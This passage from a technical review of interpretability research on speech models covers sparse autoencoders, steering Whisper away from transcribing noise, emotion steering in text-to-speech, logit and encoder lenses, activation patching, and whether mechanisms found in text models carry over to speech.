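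The concepts are also more complex than they seem. The name of the letter "A" is "ay", which slides from one vowel to another, and the name of "U" starts with a consonant. Accent combines individual vowels, rhythm, intonation and other things, so erasing it completely means erasing much of what distinguishes one pronunciation from another. Aparin and colleagues don't mention keeping training and test speakers separate in the accent task either, so the classifier may partly recognise speakers, as with the accent probe on Whisper. If it does, erasing accent would also require erasing information about speakers' voices.

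### How similar are the tests on text?

For the claim about text, Aparin and colleagues cite *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), but that study is about biology knowledge, not gender or occupation. Farrell and colleagues selected features that are active on biology texts and rarely active on Wikipedia articles, then set each one to a negative value whenever it became active. Changing 10 to 20 features made the text model Gemma 2 give wrong answers to many biology questions it had previously answered correctly.

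Setting the features to zero, as Aparin and colleagues did, didn't work for Farrell and colleagues. In one example from an earlier Gemma model, zeroing a feature for evolution and natural selection left the probability of the correct answer above 99%. Setting it to about −20 made the model over 99% confident in a wrong answer. Farrell and colleagues note that the knowledge is still in the model's weights, so a new classifier trained on the activations might well have recovered it. In the earlier model, replacing the directions of the chosen features with random ones didn't make the method less effective. At least some of the effect there may therefore have come from disrupting the model rather than from removing a concept.

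A closer match is a test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). It trains a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse female, so the classifier learns to use gender as a shortcut. The test then sets the features most related to gender to zero and, without retraining the classifier, measures how much better it identifies professions on biographies where gender no longer predicts profession.

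| | Aparin and colleagues | Farrell and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | The letter "A"; accent | Biology knowledge | Gender in biographies |
| Change to features | Set to zero | Set to a negative value when active | Set to zero |
| Measure of success | A new classifier fails | The model gives wrong answers | An existing classifier relies less on gender |
| Features in the SAE | 6,144 | About 16,000 | About 4,000 to 65,000 |
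| Features changed | 1,152; about 2,000 | 10–20 | 5–500 |

The number of features that must be removed to defeat a classifier depends heavily on whether the classifier is retrained after the removal. Suppose two features are both active whenever someone says "A", and a classifier uses only the first. Setting that feature to zero defeats the classifier, so the count is one without retraining. A retrained classifier would use the second feature instead, so the count becomes at least two. With hundreds of partly redundant features, counts with and without retraining could differ greatly for the same network.

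Dictionary size probably doesn't explain the gap. Karvonen and colleagues found that with most SAE designs, removing a fixed number of features isolated a concept less well in larger dictionaries, perhaps because of feature splitting. The text dictionaries are mostly larger, which should make concepts in text harder to erase. But the other differences all make speech look more distributed, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion that it is.

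A concept can also be spread over many SAE features while taking up little of the network's own space. If $v$ is the direction for accent, the reconstructed activation contains

$$v^\top \hat{x} = v^\top b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,(v^\top d_j),$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. With 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions, many will have a small component along $v$, and a classifier may be able to recover accent from their sum. Deleting $v$ itself would remove all of these components at once. When Liu and colleagues deleted speaker directions in this way, phones became easier to tell apart, including across speakers.

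In CLAP, the evidence for a sound label was concentrated in about eight SAE features, which also suggests that audio doesn't always require so many. One could compare speech and text more directly by applying Aparin and colleagues' procedure to gender in Gemma, retraining the classifier after each removal, and Karvonen and colleagues' procedure to accent in HuBERT.

### Steering through an SAE

Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important features can alter a model's behaviour even if a concept is spread over many. A property that is hard to erase can therefore still be easy to steer.

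The plain form of steering doesn't need an SAE. Researchers take a difference of averages $v$, like the voicing vector for WavLM, and add a multiple of it to each activation while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

With an SAE, they instead choose a few features and give each a sign in a list $s$, which is +1 to raise the feature, −1 to lower it and 0 to leave it alone. They add $\alpha s$ to the feature activations and decode the result:

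$$x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,(f(x) + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat{x} + \alpha \sum_j s_j d_j.$$

The right-hand side shows that the SAE method also adds a fixed vector, made from the directions of the chosen features. The two methods choose the vector differently, and the SAE method adds it to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$.

For example, the [b] frame used earlier to explain SAEs had the activation (2.1, 0.9, 1.0) and the reconstruction (2.1, 0.804, 1.072). Lowering the voicing feature by 2 gives (0.1, 0.804, 1.072). The first number changes as intended, but the other two also differ slightly from the original activation because the reconstruction isn't perfect. Adding the reconstruction error back would restore them to 0.9 and 1.0. Some researchers who steer text models do this, but the two Whisper studies below don't.

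### Stopping Whisper from transcribing noise

Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences from audio that contains only noise or music, which speech researchers call hallucinations. Whisper also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues counted a clip without speech as a false positive when this estimate was below 0.5. They trained a classifier to predict these errors from SAE features, took the 100 features with the largest weights, and steered them in the opposite direction.

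At a strength of $\alpha = 1$, Whisper-small's average false-positive rate on three collections of non-speech audio fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while its word error rate on clean English speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. At $\alpha = 3$, the false positives almost vanished, but the word error rate reached 98.4%, close to the 100% an empty transcript would get. Changing only ten features at $\alpha = 3$ lowered the false-positive rate to about 0.19 while keeping the word error rate at 5.4%.

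Steering accounts for only part of the improvement. Passing the activations through the SAE without changing any features already lowered the rate from 0.37 to about 0.30, roughly a quarter of the total reduction. Most of this drop came from one collection, WHAM, where the rate fell from 0.51 to 0.36. Aparin and colleagues don't know why. The score is only a proxy for hallucinations, since it measures whether Whisper detects speech, not whether it writes false text. A useful baseline would be to change the 0.5 threshold without modifying the network.

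Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, ran a larger test with nearly 27,000 non-speech clips that they hadn't used to choose the features or the strength. They also compared SAE steering with plain steering. These are the results for steering the last encoder layer:

| Model and method | Hallucination rate | English word errors (LibriSpeech clean) | Chinese character errors (AISHELL-1) |
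|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, no steering | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Whisper small, plain steering | 65.6% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| Whisper small, 25 SAE features | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Whisper large-v3, no steering | 86.9% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Whisper large-v3, plain steering | 82.4% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Whisper large-v3, 10 SAE features | 29.0% | 2.4% | 39.3% |

The hallucination rates are much higher than in the first study because the second study uses a broader criterion. It counts a clip as a hallucination if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is below 60%, or if its confidence in the text it produced is high enough. Whisper-small's word error rate on the same English recordings also differs, at 5.1% in the first study and 3.5% in the second, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

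SAE steering reduced hallucinations far more than plain steering did. On Whisper large-v3, SAE steering also did less damage to English transcripts. Plain steering improved when applied to three layers of Whisper-small at once, but the hallucination rate was still 40.6%, and the English word error rate rose to 5.0%.

The results for Chinese are much worse. Aparin, Popov and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the SAEs weren't trained on Chinese speech. Even without steering, inserting an SAE into Whisper large-v3 roughly doubled the Chinese error rate on average across layers. Adding the reconstruction error back would show how much of the damage comes from the SAE's poor reconstruction of Chinese and how much from steering. Features may also play different roles in different languages. A feature that predicts hallucinations on English-trained SAEs could help Whisper recognise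 Mandarin, and measuring word errors in English wouldn't reveal this.

The comparison with plain steering isn't quite fair, because the researchers chose the SAE features using the weights of a trained classifier but built the plain vector from a difference of averages. They had also trained classifiers on Whisper's original activations, and these detected hallucinations about as well as the SAE classifiers. Averaged over layers, the AUROC in Whisper-small was 0.76 for the original activations and 0.74 for SAE features. In Whisper large-v3, it was 0.77 and 0.80. A fairer test would be to steer along the weights of the classifier trained on the original activations. If that worked as well as the SAE, the advantage would come from using a classifier to choose the direction.

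The study also compares SAE steering with Calm-Whisper, a method that changes Whisper's decoder. Switching off a few of the decoder's attention heads lowered Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on a collection of city sounds from 96.0% to 24.1%, with a word error rate of 3.6% on clean English speech. Steering SAE features in two encoder layers gave rates of 19.9% and 3.7%, and fine-tuning the heads gave 15.5% and 2.2%. SAE steering is therefore competitive with another method that doesn't change the weights, but retraining a small part of the network works better.

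### Steering synthetic speech

In a text-to-speech model, the effect of steering is audible. Koriagin and colleagues changed single SAE features in layer 20 of CosyVoice3 while it generated speech, using 40 voices and 10 texts. Raising a laughter feature increased the probability of laughter, as judged by a classifier, from 0.015 to 0.791. Another feature changed the speaker's perceived gender. Steering it in one direction raised a classifier's probability that the voice was male from 0.629 to 0.944, and steering it in the other lowered that probability to 0.063. A third feature controlled speed, lengthening the voiced part of an utterance from 3.96 to 10.57 seconds or shortening it to 2.75 seconds.

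This is stronger causal evidence than adding a voicing vector to WavLM's output, because the rest of CosyVoice3's network processes the changed activations and generates new tokens from them. But the laughter, gender and speed features aren't typical of the dictionary, because Koriagin and colleagues looked for features that predict controllable properties and tested candidates by steering them. The large effects show that such features exist, but we can't infer from them how many of the 16,384 features have clear effects.

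These results come from comparing steered speech with unsteered speech, so they don't show whether the SAE was necessary. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) applies activation steering to the same kind of property, so a direct comparison should be feasible. CosyVoice3 also accepts written instructions about the voice, so asking it to laugh would be another natural baseline.

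In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) include a plain steering vector. They used the IndexTTS2 model to generate the same sentences in the same voices with different emotions. For each emotion, they compared how many emotional and neutral utterances activated each of the 4,096 SAE features, and picked the six features with the largest increase over neutral. All six anger features were active in every angry utterance and in none of the matching neutral ones.

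Matching the sentences and voices makes it much more likely that the features reflect emotion. Matching is harder for a speaker's age, gender or accent because, as Wang and colleagues note, these traits have no natural neutral version and real recordings also differ in other ways.

Du and colleagues then steered neutral speech toward each emotion. They measured how similar the results were to real emotional speech and asked 20 people to rate them from 0 to 5:

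| Steering method | Anger similarity | Happiness similarity | Sadness similarity | Emotion rating | Naturalness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six selected SAE features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 | 3.49 |
| Plain steering | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 | 3.38 |
| Six random SAE features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 | 3.22 |

The SAE and the plain vector are nearly tied. Their similarity scores differ by at most 0.006, and their ratings differ by about 0.1, which is small with only 20 listeners. Listeners rated random features much lower, although the similarity score for anger is only 0.02 lower. The similarity score is evidently not very sensitive to what people hear, which is a reason to be careful with other steering results that rely only on classifiers.

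An SAE may still be useful when it performs no better than a plain vector, because researchers can examine and change its features separately. One emotion-related feature raised the average pitch by 23 Hz and made the speech louder, with no significant change in duration. A plain anger vector combines all such changes. However, one could also build a plain vector for pitch alone by comparing high- and low-pitched speech, so separate control doesn't require an SAE.

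### Do SAEs beat simple baselines?

In text models, SAEs often fail to outperform simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that SAEs had no advantage over linear probes. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks, although SAE features were clearly better than single dimensions of the original activations at detecting concepts. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering, and that prompting the model was much more effective than any other method.

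Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs because it used poorly chosen features. Instead of relying on automatic descriptions, they selected features using topic tags that people had attached to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. SAE steering then came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but still trailed prompting. They consider prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since the model was trained to follow instructions.

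Much of the apparent success in speech may come from using labelled examples to select features, as the Whisper and emotion studies did. This approach also worked better in text. For detection, SAE features were about as good as the original activations in Whisper, much as Kantamneni and colleagues found in text. For emotion, SAE features barely beat a plain steering vector. The main exception is that they reduced Whisper's hallucinations much more than a plain vector did, but that comparison used a classifier to choose the SAE features and not the plain vector.

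When vision researchers use an SAE to remove a concept from an image generator, they succeed if the generator stops drawing that concept. This is more like stopping Whisper from transcribing noise than removing every trace of "A" from HuBERT. An even closer speech equivalent would be to suppress laughter in CosyVoice3 when the instructions ask for laughter, and compare SAE steering with a plain laughter vector. Listeners could judge whether the laughter was gone and whether the rest of the speech was intact.

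## Do mechanisms found in text models recur when the input is speech?

Steering can push a network into behaviour it would never show without it, so it doesn't show whether the network relies on a feature when processing ordinary speech. This matters for comparing modalities because a model can represent a property clearly in both text and speech but use it only in text.

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested DeSTA2.5-Audio, a text language model connected to Whisper's encoder, on recordings with matching words, some spoken as questions and some as statements. Activations late in the language model separated the two perfectly, but the model answered "statement" every time. It recognised questions only when given a written description of the intonation. The paper tested eleven combinations of four models and three collections of recordings. In seven, the model also underused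 information in its activations, though usually less severely.

Peng and Nuchged then steered each model along the average difference between the two classes, changing only the activation at the position where the answer starts. This made the intended answer more likely in all 18 cases they tested. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips labelled angry rose from 37% to 100%. They acknowledge that a strong enough push also flips clips from the other class, so the edit biases the answer without making the model better at telling the classes apart. Steering also worked for emotion in Phi-4-multimodal, although its audio encoder had lost much of that information. They also chose the layer to steer because its activations already pointed toward the right answer words. The comparison with the written cue is therefore better evidence than the edits that these models fail to use some of the information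 they represent.

### Reading predictions layer by layer

A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The logit lens, a method that researchers introduced for text models in 2020, applies this step to earlier layers:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\operatorname{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big).$$

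Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, Norm rescales it as the model does before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "tip" has the highest probability at layer 20 of 32, a usable prediction is available twelve layers before the last. This works because middle layers often use a format similar to the last layer's.

Whisper's decoder produces text tokens, so the logit lens applies to it directly. Glazer and colleagues used the lens on Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio with 600 utterances in six languages. The probability of the token that the model eventually produced stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply, but was high only in the last three layers. From around layer 25, the next most probable tokens also sounded more like the one produced. The lens may mislead in early layers. In layer 1, it gave Whisper's top token a probability of 1,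 which then collapsed. Whisper is very unlikely to have determined the word that early, so the high probability is probably an artefact of decoding layer 1 as if it used the final layer's format.

Whisper's encoder never outputs words, so the lens can't be applied to it in the same way. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, skip the remaining encoder layers and pass an intermediate layer straight to the decoder:

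$$\text{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \text{Dec}\big(f(\text{Enc}(x)_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the normalisation that the encoder's output usually goes through. They tried this on Whisper-medium, which has 24 encoder layers, with a recording about "turning off gadgets that are not in use". The first seven layers gave an empty transcript, and the next seven gave unrelated text such as "tornado". From layer 15, the decoder wrote almost the whole sentence, with "not news" in place of "not in use", and from layer 21 it got that right too. Most recordings in the nine languages they tested followed a similar course.

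Glazer and colleagues applied the same procedure, which they call Encoder Lens, to Whisper-large-v3 and got correct transcripts at much later layers. Up to about layer 22, the decoder mostly produced nothing or only punctuation. Around layers 20 to 27, its output sometimes started correctly and then diverged from the audio, so that "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Many transcripts then became repetitive, and only the last two of the 32 layers gave fluent, correct text.

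The larger model may recognise words before its last layer. Its decoder was trained on the last layer alone, and earlier layers may contain the words in a form it can't use, a problem that Langedijk and colleagues call representational drift. Qwen2-Audio, which shares the encoder, provides some evidence for this. Glazer and colleagues found that it transcribes reliably from the encoder's last five layers, so the words must already be available in layers that Whisper's own decoder can't transcribe. Given earlier layers, Qwen2-Audio wrote "Kids are talking by the door", a phrase it had probably memorised from an emotion dataset, for 390 of 400 recordings. The method therefore shows what a particular decoder can extract from a layer, which may be much less than the layer contains.

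The lens needs another adjustment for speech language models, because a spoken word covers many tokens and it isn't known in advance which of them will decode to the word. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) align each word with its stretch of speech tokens and count it as recovered if the lens ranks its text token among the top ten at any position in that stretch, in any layer. In a version of Llama 3.2 trained on mixed speech and text, this recovered 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural speech. The rule gives each word hundreds of chances to match, but random words of similar frequency were recovered much less often under the same rule. After a spoken prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the lens also showed "London", which was not in the prompt. Sternberg and colleagues mention a similar result for images,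 where the lens turned a vision-language model's image tokens into words.

Models with more of this hidden transcription also did better on spoken tests of factual knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models use the transcription. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested whether two other speech models do, by erasing the directions in their activations that predict text, and concluded that the models need them. But Billa also erased these directions while the models were writing their answers, which could disrupt the writing even in a model that understood the speech without a hidden transcript. Erasing them only at the audio positions would test whether the models need the transcript to understand speech.

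### Swapping activations between runs

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, save a component's activation from one run and insert it into the other. Glazer and colleagues write the general form as

$$\tilde{a}_C = (1-\alpha)\,a_C^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,a_C^{\text{ref}},$$

where $C$ is the component, such as one attention head, and $\alpha = 1$ replaces its activation completely. If the output changes, the component has a causal role. Ablation is a simpler version that sets the activation to zero.

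In text, researchers can swap activations between two prompts that differ in a single token, such as "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is", because every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Two recordings rarely line up like this. "France" may last five frames longer than "Italy", which shifts everything after it. Speech researchers often use noise as the second input, or align the words with the recording before choosing where to intervene. Peng and Nuchged avoided the problem by swapping only the activation at the position where the answer starts.

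### Stopping repetition loops

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating words. A recording of someone saying "hey" ten times can produce hundreds of repetitions. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to cause such loops, then patched or ablated the components of each decoder layer. Only cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output, had a measurable effect. Patching it in layer 23 resolved 76% of cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Targeting just one head in layer 18, out of 640 in the decoder, suppressed repetition by 78.1%.

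It is unclear what the 78.1% measures, because no whole number of recordings out of 102 gives that percentage. It may refer to a smaller set or to the amount of repeated text. If it is roughly the share of loops that stopped, about two thirds of the loops could be stopped by either the head in layer 18 or the patch in layer 23 alone, since the two together account for only 89%. The head would then be one of several places where a loop can be stopped, and we couldn't say that the loop originates there. Glazer and colleagues don't mention testing the head on recordings that weren't used to find it, or measuring how the intervention affects ordinary transcripts.

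The method succeeded in finding this head, but that doesn't show that a mechanism from text models recurs. Text models like Llama have no cross-attention to a separate encoder, so they can't contain a direct counterpart.

### Does context bias start in the encoder?

Speech recognition models sometimes write a word that fits the sentence instead of the one they heard. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences to provoke this, such as one with "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper made the expected kind of error in 153 of them. They then replaced activations throughout the encoder and decoder with activations from white noise. Surprisingly, this often brought back the spoken word:

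| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Context-driven errors | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 | 171 |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 | 147 |

They conclude that the encoder represents contextual expectations and that some of the bias originates there. The study doesn't define "restored", but the encoder and decoder counts for Whisper add up to 256, and there were only 136 errors, so 120 of them could be corrected through either the encoder or the decoder. An error probably counts as restored if any one of the many interventions corrected it.

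This makes the percentage much less impressive. Whisper-large-v3 has 32 encoder layers with two main parts each and 32 decoder layers with three, which gives 160 places to intervene even before counting individual heads. Suppose each intervention had only a 1.4% chance of restoring the word, independently of the others. At least one would succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{160} \approx 0.90.$$

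This shows that a very weak effect could produce a figure like 88.9%, though it doesn't estimate the true rate, because real interventions aren't independent. "Lice" is also the most likely alternative to "rice" in these recordings, so a small disturbance may be enough to make the model output it. One could test this by applying the same noise to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and counting how often "rice" turns into "lice".

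The results show that changing the encoder's activations can change which word Whisper writes, but neither these results nor the semantic probes discussed earlier can establish where the preference for "rice" comes from. Noise in the encoder may blur the surrounding words and give the decoder less context, even if the preference arises in the decoder. A more direct test would take the encoder's output for "lice" from a neutral sentence and paste it into the sentence about food. If Whisper still wrote "rice", the decoder would be enough to produce the bias. If it wrote "lice", the encoder's use of context would be the more likely cause.

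### Recalling facts from speech

Factual recall is a better test of whether a mechanism carries over, because researchers already know roughly how it works in text models. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin et al., 2026) studies it in SpiritLM. This model started as the text model Llama 2 and was further trained on mixed sequences of text and speech tokens, so the same network can receive a question in either form.

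They used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that Meng and colleagues applied to facts in text models in 2022. It requires three runs. In the first, the model receives "The capital of Italy is" and gives "Rome" some probability. In the second, noise added to the subject, "Italy", makes "Rome" less likely. The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activation of one component $C$ at one position. The indirect effect is the amount of probability that comes back:

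$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise, clean } C}(\text{Rome}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Rome}).$$

In text models, the effect is strong around the subject, particularly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, and at the last token in the upper layers. Modica and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in SpiritLM with text prompts. With spoken prompts, the effect was much weaker and more spread out, though some remained around the subject.

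This could mean that SpiritLM recalls facts differently when the prompt is spoken, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations, such as unclear synthetic speech. Whisper-small got 19% of the words in the spoken prompts wrong, and Modica and colleagues attribute this partly to proper nouns, which are often the subjects of the prompts. They kept only prompts that SpiritLM answered at least partly correctly, which should remove the worst recordings. SpiritLM could still have been less sure of its answers from speech, which would leave less probability to restore. Dividing each effect by the total drop in probability that the noise caused would correct for this.

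Alignment errors could also shrink the effect. Modica and colleagues located each subject with a program that aligns text and audio, and checked the results by hand. But HuBERT, which supplies the speech tokens, mixes information from neighbouring sounds into every frame, so some trace of "Italy" might survive in tokens outside the noisy stretch.

The number of speech tokens seems a more serious problem. Suppose restoring the text token "Italy" raises the probability of "Rome" by 0.4. If the spoken name takes 20 tokens that contribute equally, restoring one of them might raise it by only 0.02. Averaged over the name's tokens, the effect would look weak and diffuse even if the mechanism were identical. Restoring all 20 tokens at once would test this.

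Even in text, splitting a word into several tokens may affect how many layers a model needs to process it. When Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5, a text model, for the capitals of 193 countries, its answers were most accurate when decoded from intermediate encoder layers if the prompts had normal capitalization, but from the last layer if they were in lower case. The tokenizer split 188 of the country names into several tokens in lower case, compared with 87 with normal capitalization. The researchers suggest that the model has to assemble a split name before it can look up the capital. A spoken name is split far more finely, so assembling it may take more layers.

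Attention to speech is also more spread out in Qwen2.5-Omni. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, gave the model the same questions as text and as speech. In layers 23 to 28, 90% of its attention was typically spread over 3.7 times as many tokens when the question was spoken. They also found that speech and text could have similar representations in the middle layers and still lead to different answers in the late ones. It therefore remains plausible that a mechanism transfers only partly to speech in SpiritLM, and Modica and colleagues say their evidence can't settle the question.

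### Induction heads do work on speech tokens

At least one mechanism found in text models also works in SpiritLM, despite the synthetic speech and discrete tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) looked for induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. If a text contains "bad tip" and later "bad", such a head makes "tip" more likely to come next. In text models, these heads help with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

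Pouw and colleagues gave SpiritLM written sentences paired with synthetic recordings of them, followed by a new sentence to read aloud. The model began doing the task after one example. They then scored every attention head on how much it attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, separately for speech and text, and listed the 50 highest-scoring heads for each. The two lists had half their heads in common. SpiritLM is built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 1,024 heads, so two random lists would share only two or three on average.

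Switching off the 50 heads on the speech list removed the model's ability to learn from the examples, while switching off 50 random heads did little harm. Switching off only the 25 heads unique to the speech list did about as much harm as switching off all 50, and switching off those unique to the text list did less. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than similar activations would be. But the model had to produce speech, so switching off speech heads may have damaged its speech production in general, not just its ability to learn from examples. Testing the same heads on transcription, where the output is text, would help distinguish these effects.

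*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, and found that the function-vector heads drive in-context learning in text models. Pouw and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds. The same heads often score fairly high on both measures, so an experiment that removes induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads.

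Induction may carry over to speech more easily than factual recall because a head can match two identical speech tokens even if nothing in the network identifies the word they belong to, whereas recalling a capital requires recognising a name spread over many tokens. However, the experiments differ too much to establish this, because Pouw and colleagues removed dozens of heads at once, while Modica and colleagues restored one component at a time.

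### How far does the encoder look?

Attention in Whisper's encoder seems quite different from the content matching of induction heads. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* found that frames in Whisper-tiny's encoder mostly attend to their neighbours in time. It tested whether this local attention is enough for transcription by limiting each frame to the $k$ nearest frames on either side and transcribing a clip from a talk show. At $k = 75$, or 1.5 seconds each way, the transcript still included celebrities, hot questions and hot wings, but it omitted the opening words and added an invented introduction. At $k = 20$, the transcript contained only "I'm joined today", which wasn't in the original transcript.

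The study describes the result at 75 frames as reasonably precise, which is generous, and it shows only this one clip. The 75-frame limit also applies to each layer separately, so information can still travel up to 300 frames, or six seconds, across Whisper-tiny's four encoder layers. However, the model was not trained with a restricted window, so some of the errors may come from the sudden change.

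A second test, on the encoder's output, supports locality more directly. Replacing the first second of output frames with frames from silent padding removed "hot ones" from the transcript and left the rest intact. Replacing a later half-second of frames removed "answer hot questions". The decoder must therefore get most of its information about a word from frames close to when the speaker said it.

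Later studies of other speech models agree in part. *Do we really need Self-Attention for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition?* (2026) examined a 12-layer recogniser that processes audio in 1.28-second chunks. Its attention stayed mostly local within each chunk, and it still performed reasonably when the researchers masked everything except the central diagonals of its attention maps. But this network also has convolution layers that combine nearby frames, and the chunks prevent it from looking far ahead. *On-device Streaming Discrete Speech Units* (2025) limited attention in self-supervised models and found that wider windows helped, with diminishing gains. Windows that covered only the past or only the future did much worse than two-sided windows of the same size. Engineers also use short windows in practice. For example, the encoder of *Moonshine v2* (2026) uses sliding-window attention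 to transcribe speech as it arrives.

These studies show that speech encoders can often work with limited context, but not that the larger Whisper models attend as locally as Whisper-tiny. It would be particularly useful to repeat the window test on Whisper-large-v3 with the "white lice" sentences. If a narrower window made Whisper write "lice" more often without increasing its other errors, that would be better evidence for context bias in the encoder than the white-noise experiment provides.

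## Is modality the cause, or are architecture and training?

Attention in Whisper-tiny's encoder is mostly local, while induction heads in Llama 2 can attend to tokens anywhere earlier in the text. This difference alone doesn't show that modality is the cause, because the models also differ in architecture, objective, tokenisation, scale and training data. Whisper-tiny has a four-layer encoder that receives 1,500 frames and learns from transcripts, while Llama 2 is a much larger decoder that learns to predict the next token. The labels used to study speech and text models usually differ too, with phones for speech and words or topics for text.

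Some designs keep more of these factors constant:

| Design | Holds fixed | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Speech encoder against text decoder | Very little | All of the above |
| One modality, one change to training | Modality, architecture, audio | The chosen part of training |
| One network, speech and text input | Weights of the shared layers, sentences | Modality, sequence length, separate encoders, amount of training on each |
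| Two networks, same sentences | Sentences, analysis | Modality, architecture, objective, training data |
| Two networks, same objective | Form of the loss, most of the architecture | Modality, training data, input encoding, masking |

### Changing one thing within speech

Experiments that use only speech show how much training alone can do. Pasad and colleagues linked the layers where phone and word information peaks to a model's pre-training objective. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, tested the loss function separately from iterative refinement. They trained the ordinary HuBERT and a version that differed only in using wav2vec 2.0's loss function, each for two rounds, with new labels in the second round.

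The loss function made little difference, but the training round mattered a lot. After the first round, word information peaked at layers 6 and 7 with a CCA score of about 0.6, then fell almost to its starting level in later layers. After the second round, it peaked at layer 9 with a score of about 0.66 and fell much less. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many steps as both rounds combined resembled the first-round models, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

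*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2020) found that the training objective affects similarity between speech models more than the architecture does. This is compatible with Huo and Dunbar's result, because the objectives in the older study also differ in what the model predicts. If new labels can move the peak for words by two or three layers in otherwise identical speech models, a similar difference between HuBERT and BERT is weak evidence that modality is the cause.

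Low overlap between a speech model and a text model may not be due to modality, since two speech models can also have little overlap. *Speech Representation Analysis based on Inter- and Intra-Model Similarities* (2024) found that individual neurons in one speech model have few close counterparts in another, as earlier work had found for text models. The SAE features of HuBERT and Whisper also barely overlap. A comparison between a speech model and a text model therefore needs a comparison between two speech models as a baseline.

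Sternberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment to find out where hidden transcription in speech language models comes from. They trained several versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama. When they started from a pretrained text model and mixed speech and text within sequences, 49% of words were recoverable. This fell to 4% without the mixed sequences and 0.2% with speech alone. Randomly initialised versions also showed only weak signs of transcription. All these networks received speech, so hidden transcription depends on how a network learned and isn't a general property of speech processing.

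### One network, two kinds of input

*How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared activations for the same sentences as speech and as text, in 30 languages. It used SVCCA, which reduces each set of activations to its main directions before applying CCA. In all three models, speech and text became less similar in the first layers and then more similar with depth. The similarity was lower for languages with little training data, a difference in training rather than modality.

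Speech sequences are much longer than text sequences, so these models shorten them. Seamless and SALMONN reduce the length by a fixed factor, which brought speech slightly closer to text, but mainly in languages with more training data. SONAR averages each sentence into a single vector, and its gap between speech and text shrank the most. But SONAR also has a loss that directly rewards matching speech and text vectors, so the experiment can't show how much the averaging contributed.

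In Seamless and SALMONN, a written sentence was usually more similar to at least one of its written translations than to its own spoken version. Lee and colleagues conclude that the modality gap is larger than the language gap. But the comparison favors text, because it uses the closest of 29 translations and only one recording.

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, looked at single neurons in SeamlessM4T v2, whose text decoder serves both speech and text input. They had the model translate five languages into English and found the 1,000 decoder neurons that best identified each input language, separately for speech and text. If $A_i$ is the set for language $i$ from speech and $B_j$ the set for language $j$ from text, the share of the overlap that falls on matching languages is

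$$\frac{\sum_i |A_i \cap B_i|}{\sum_{i,j} |A_i \cap B_j|}.$$

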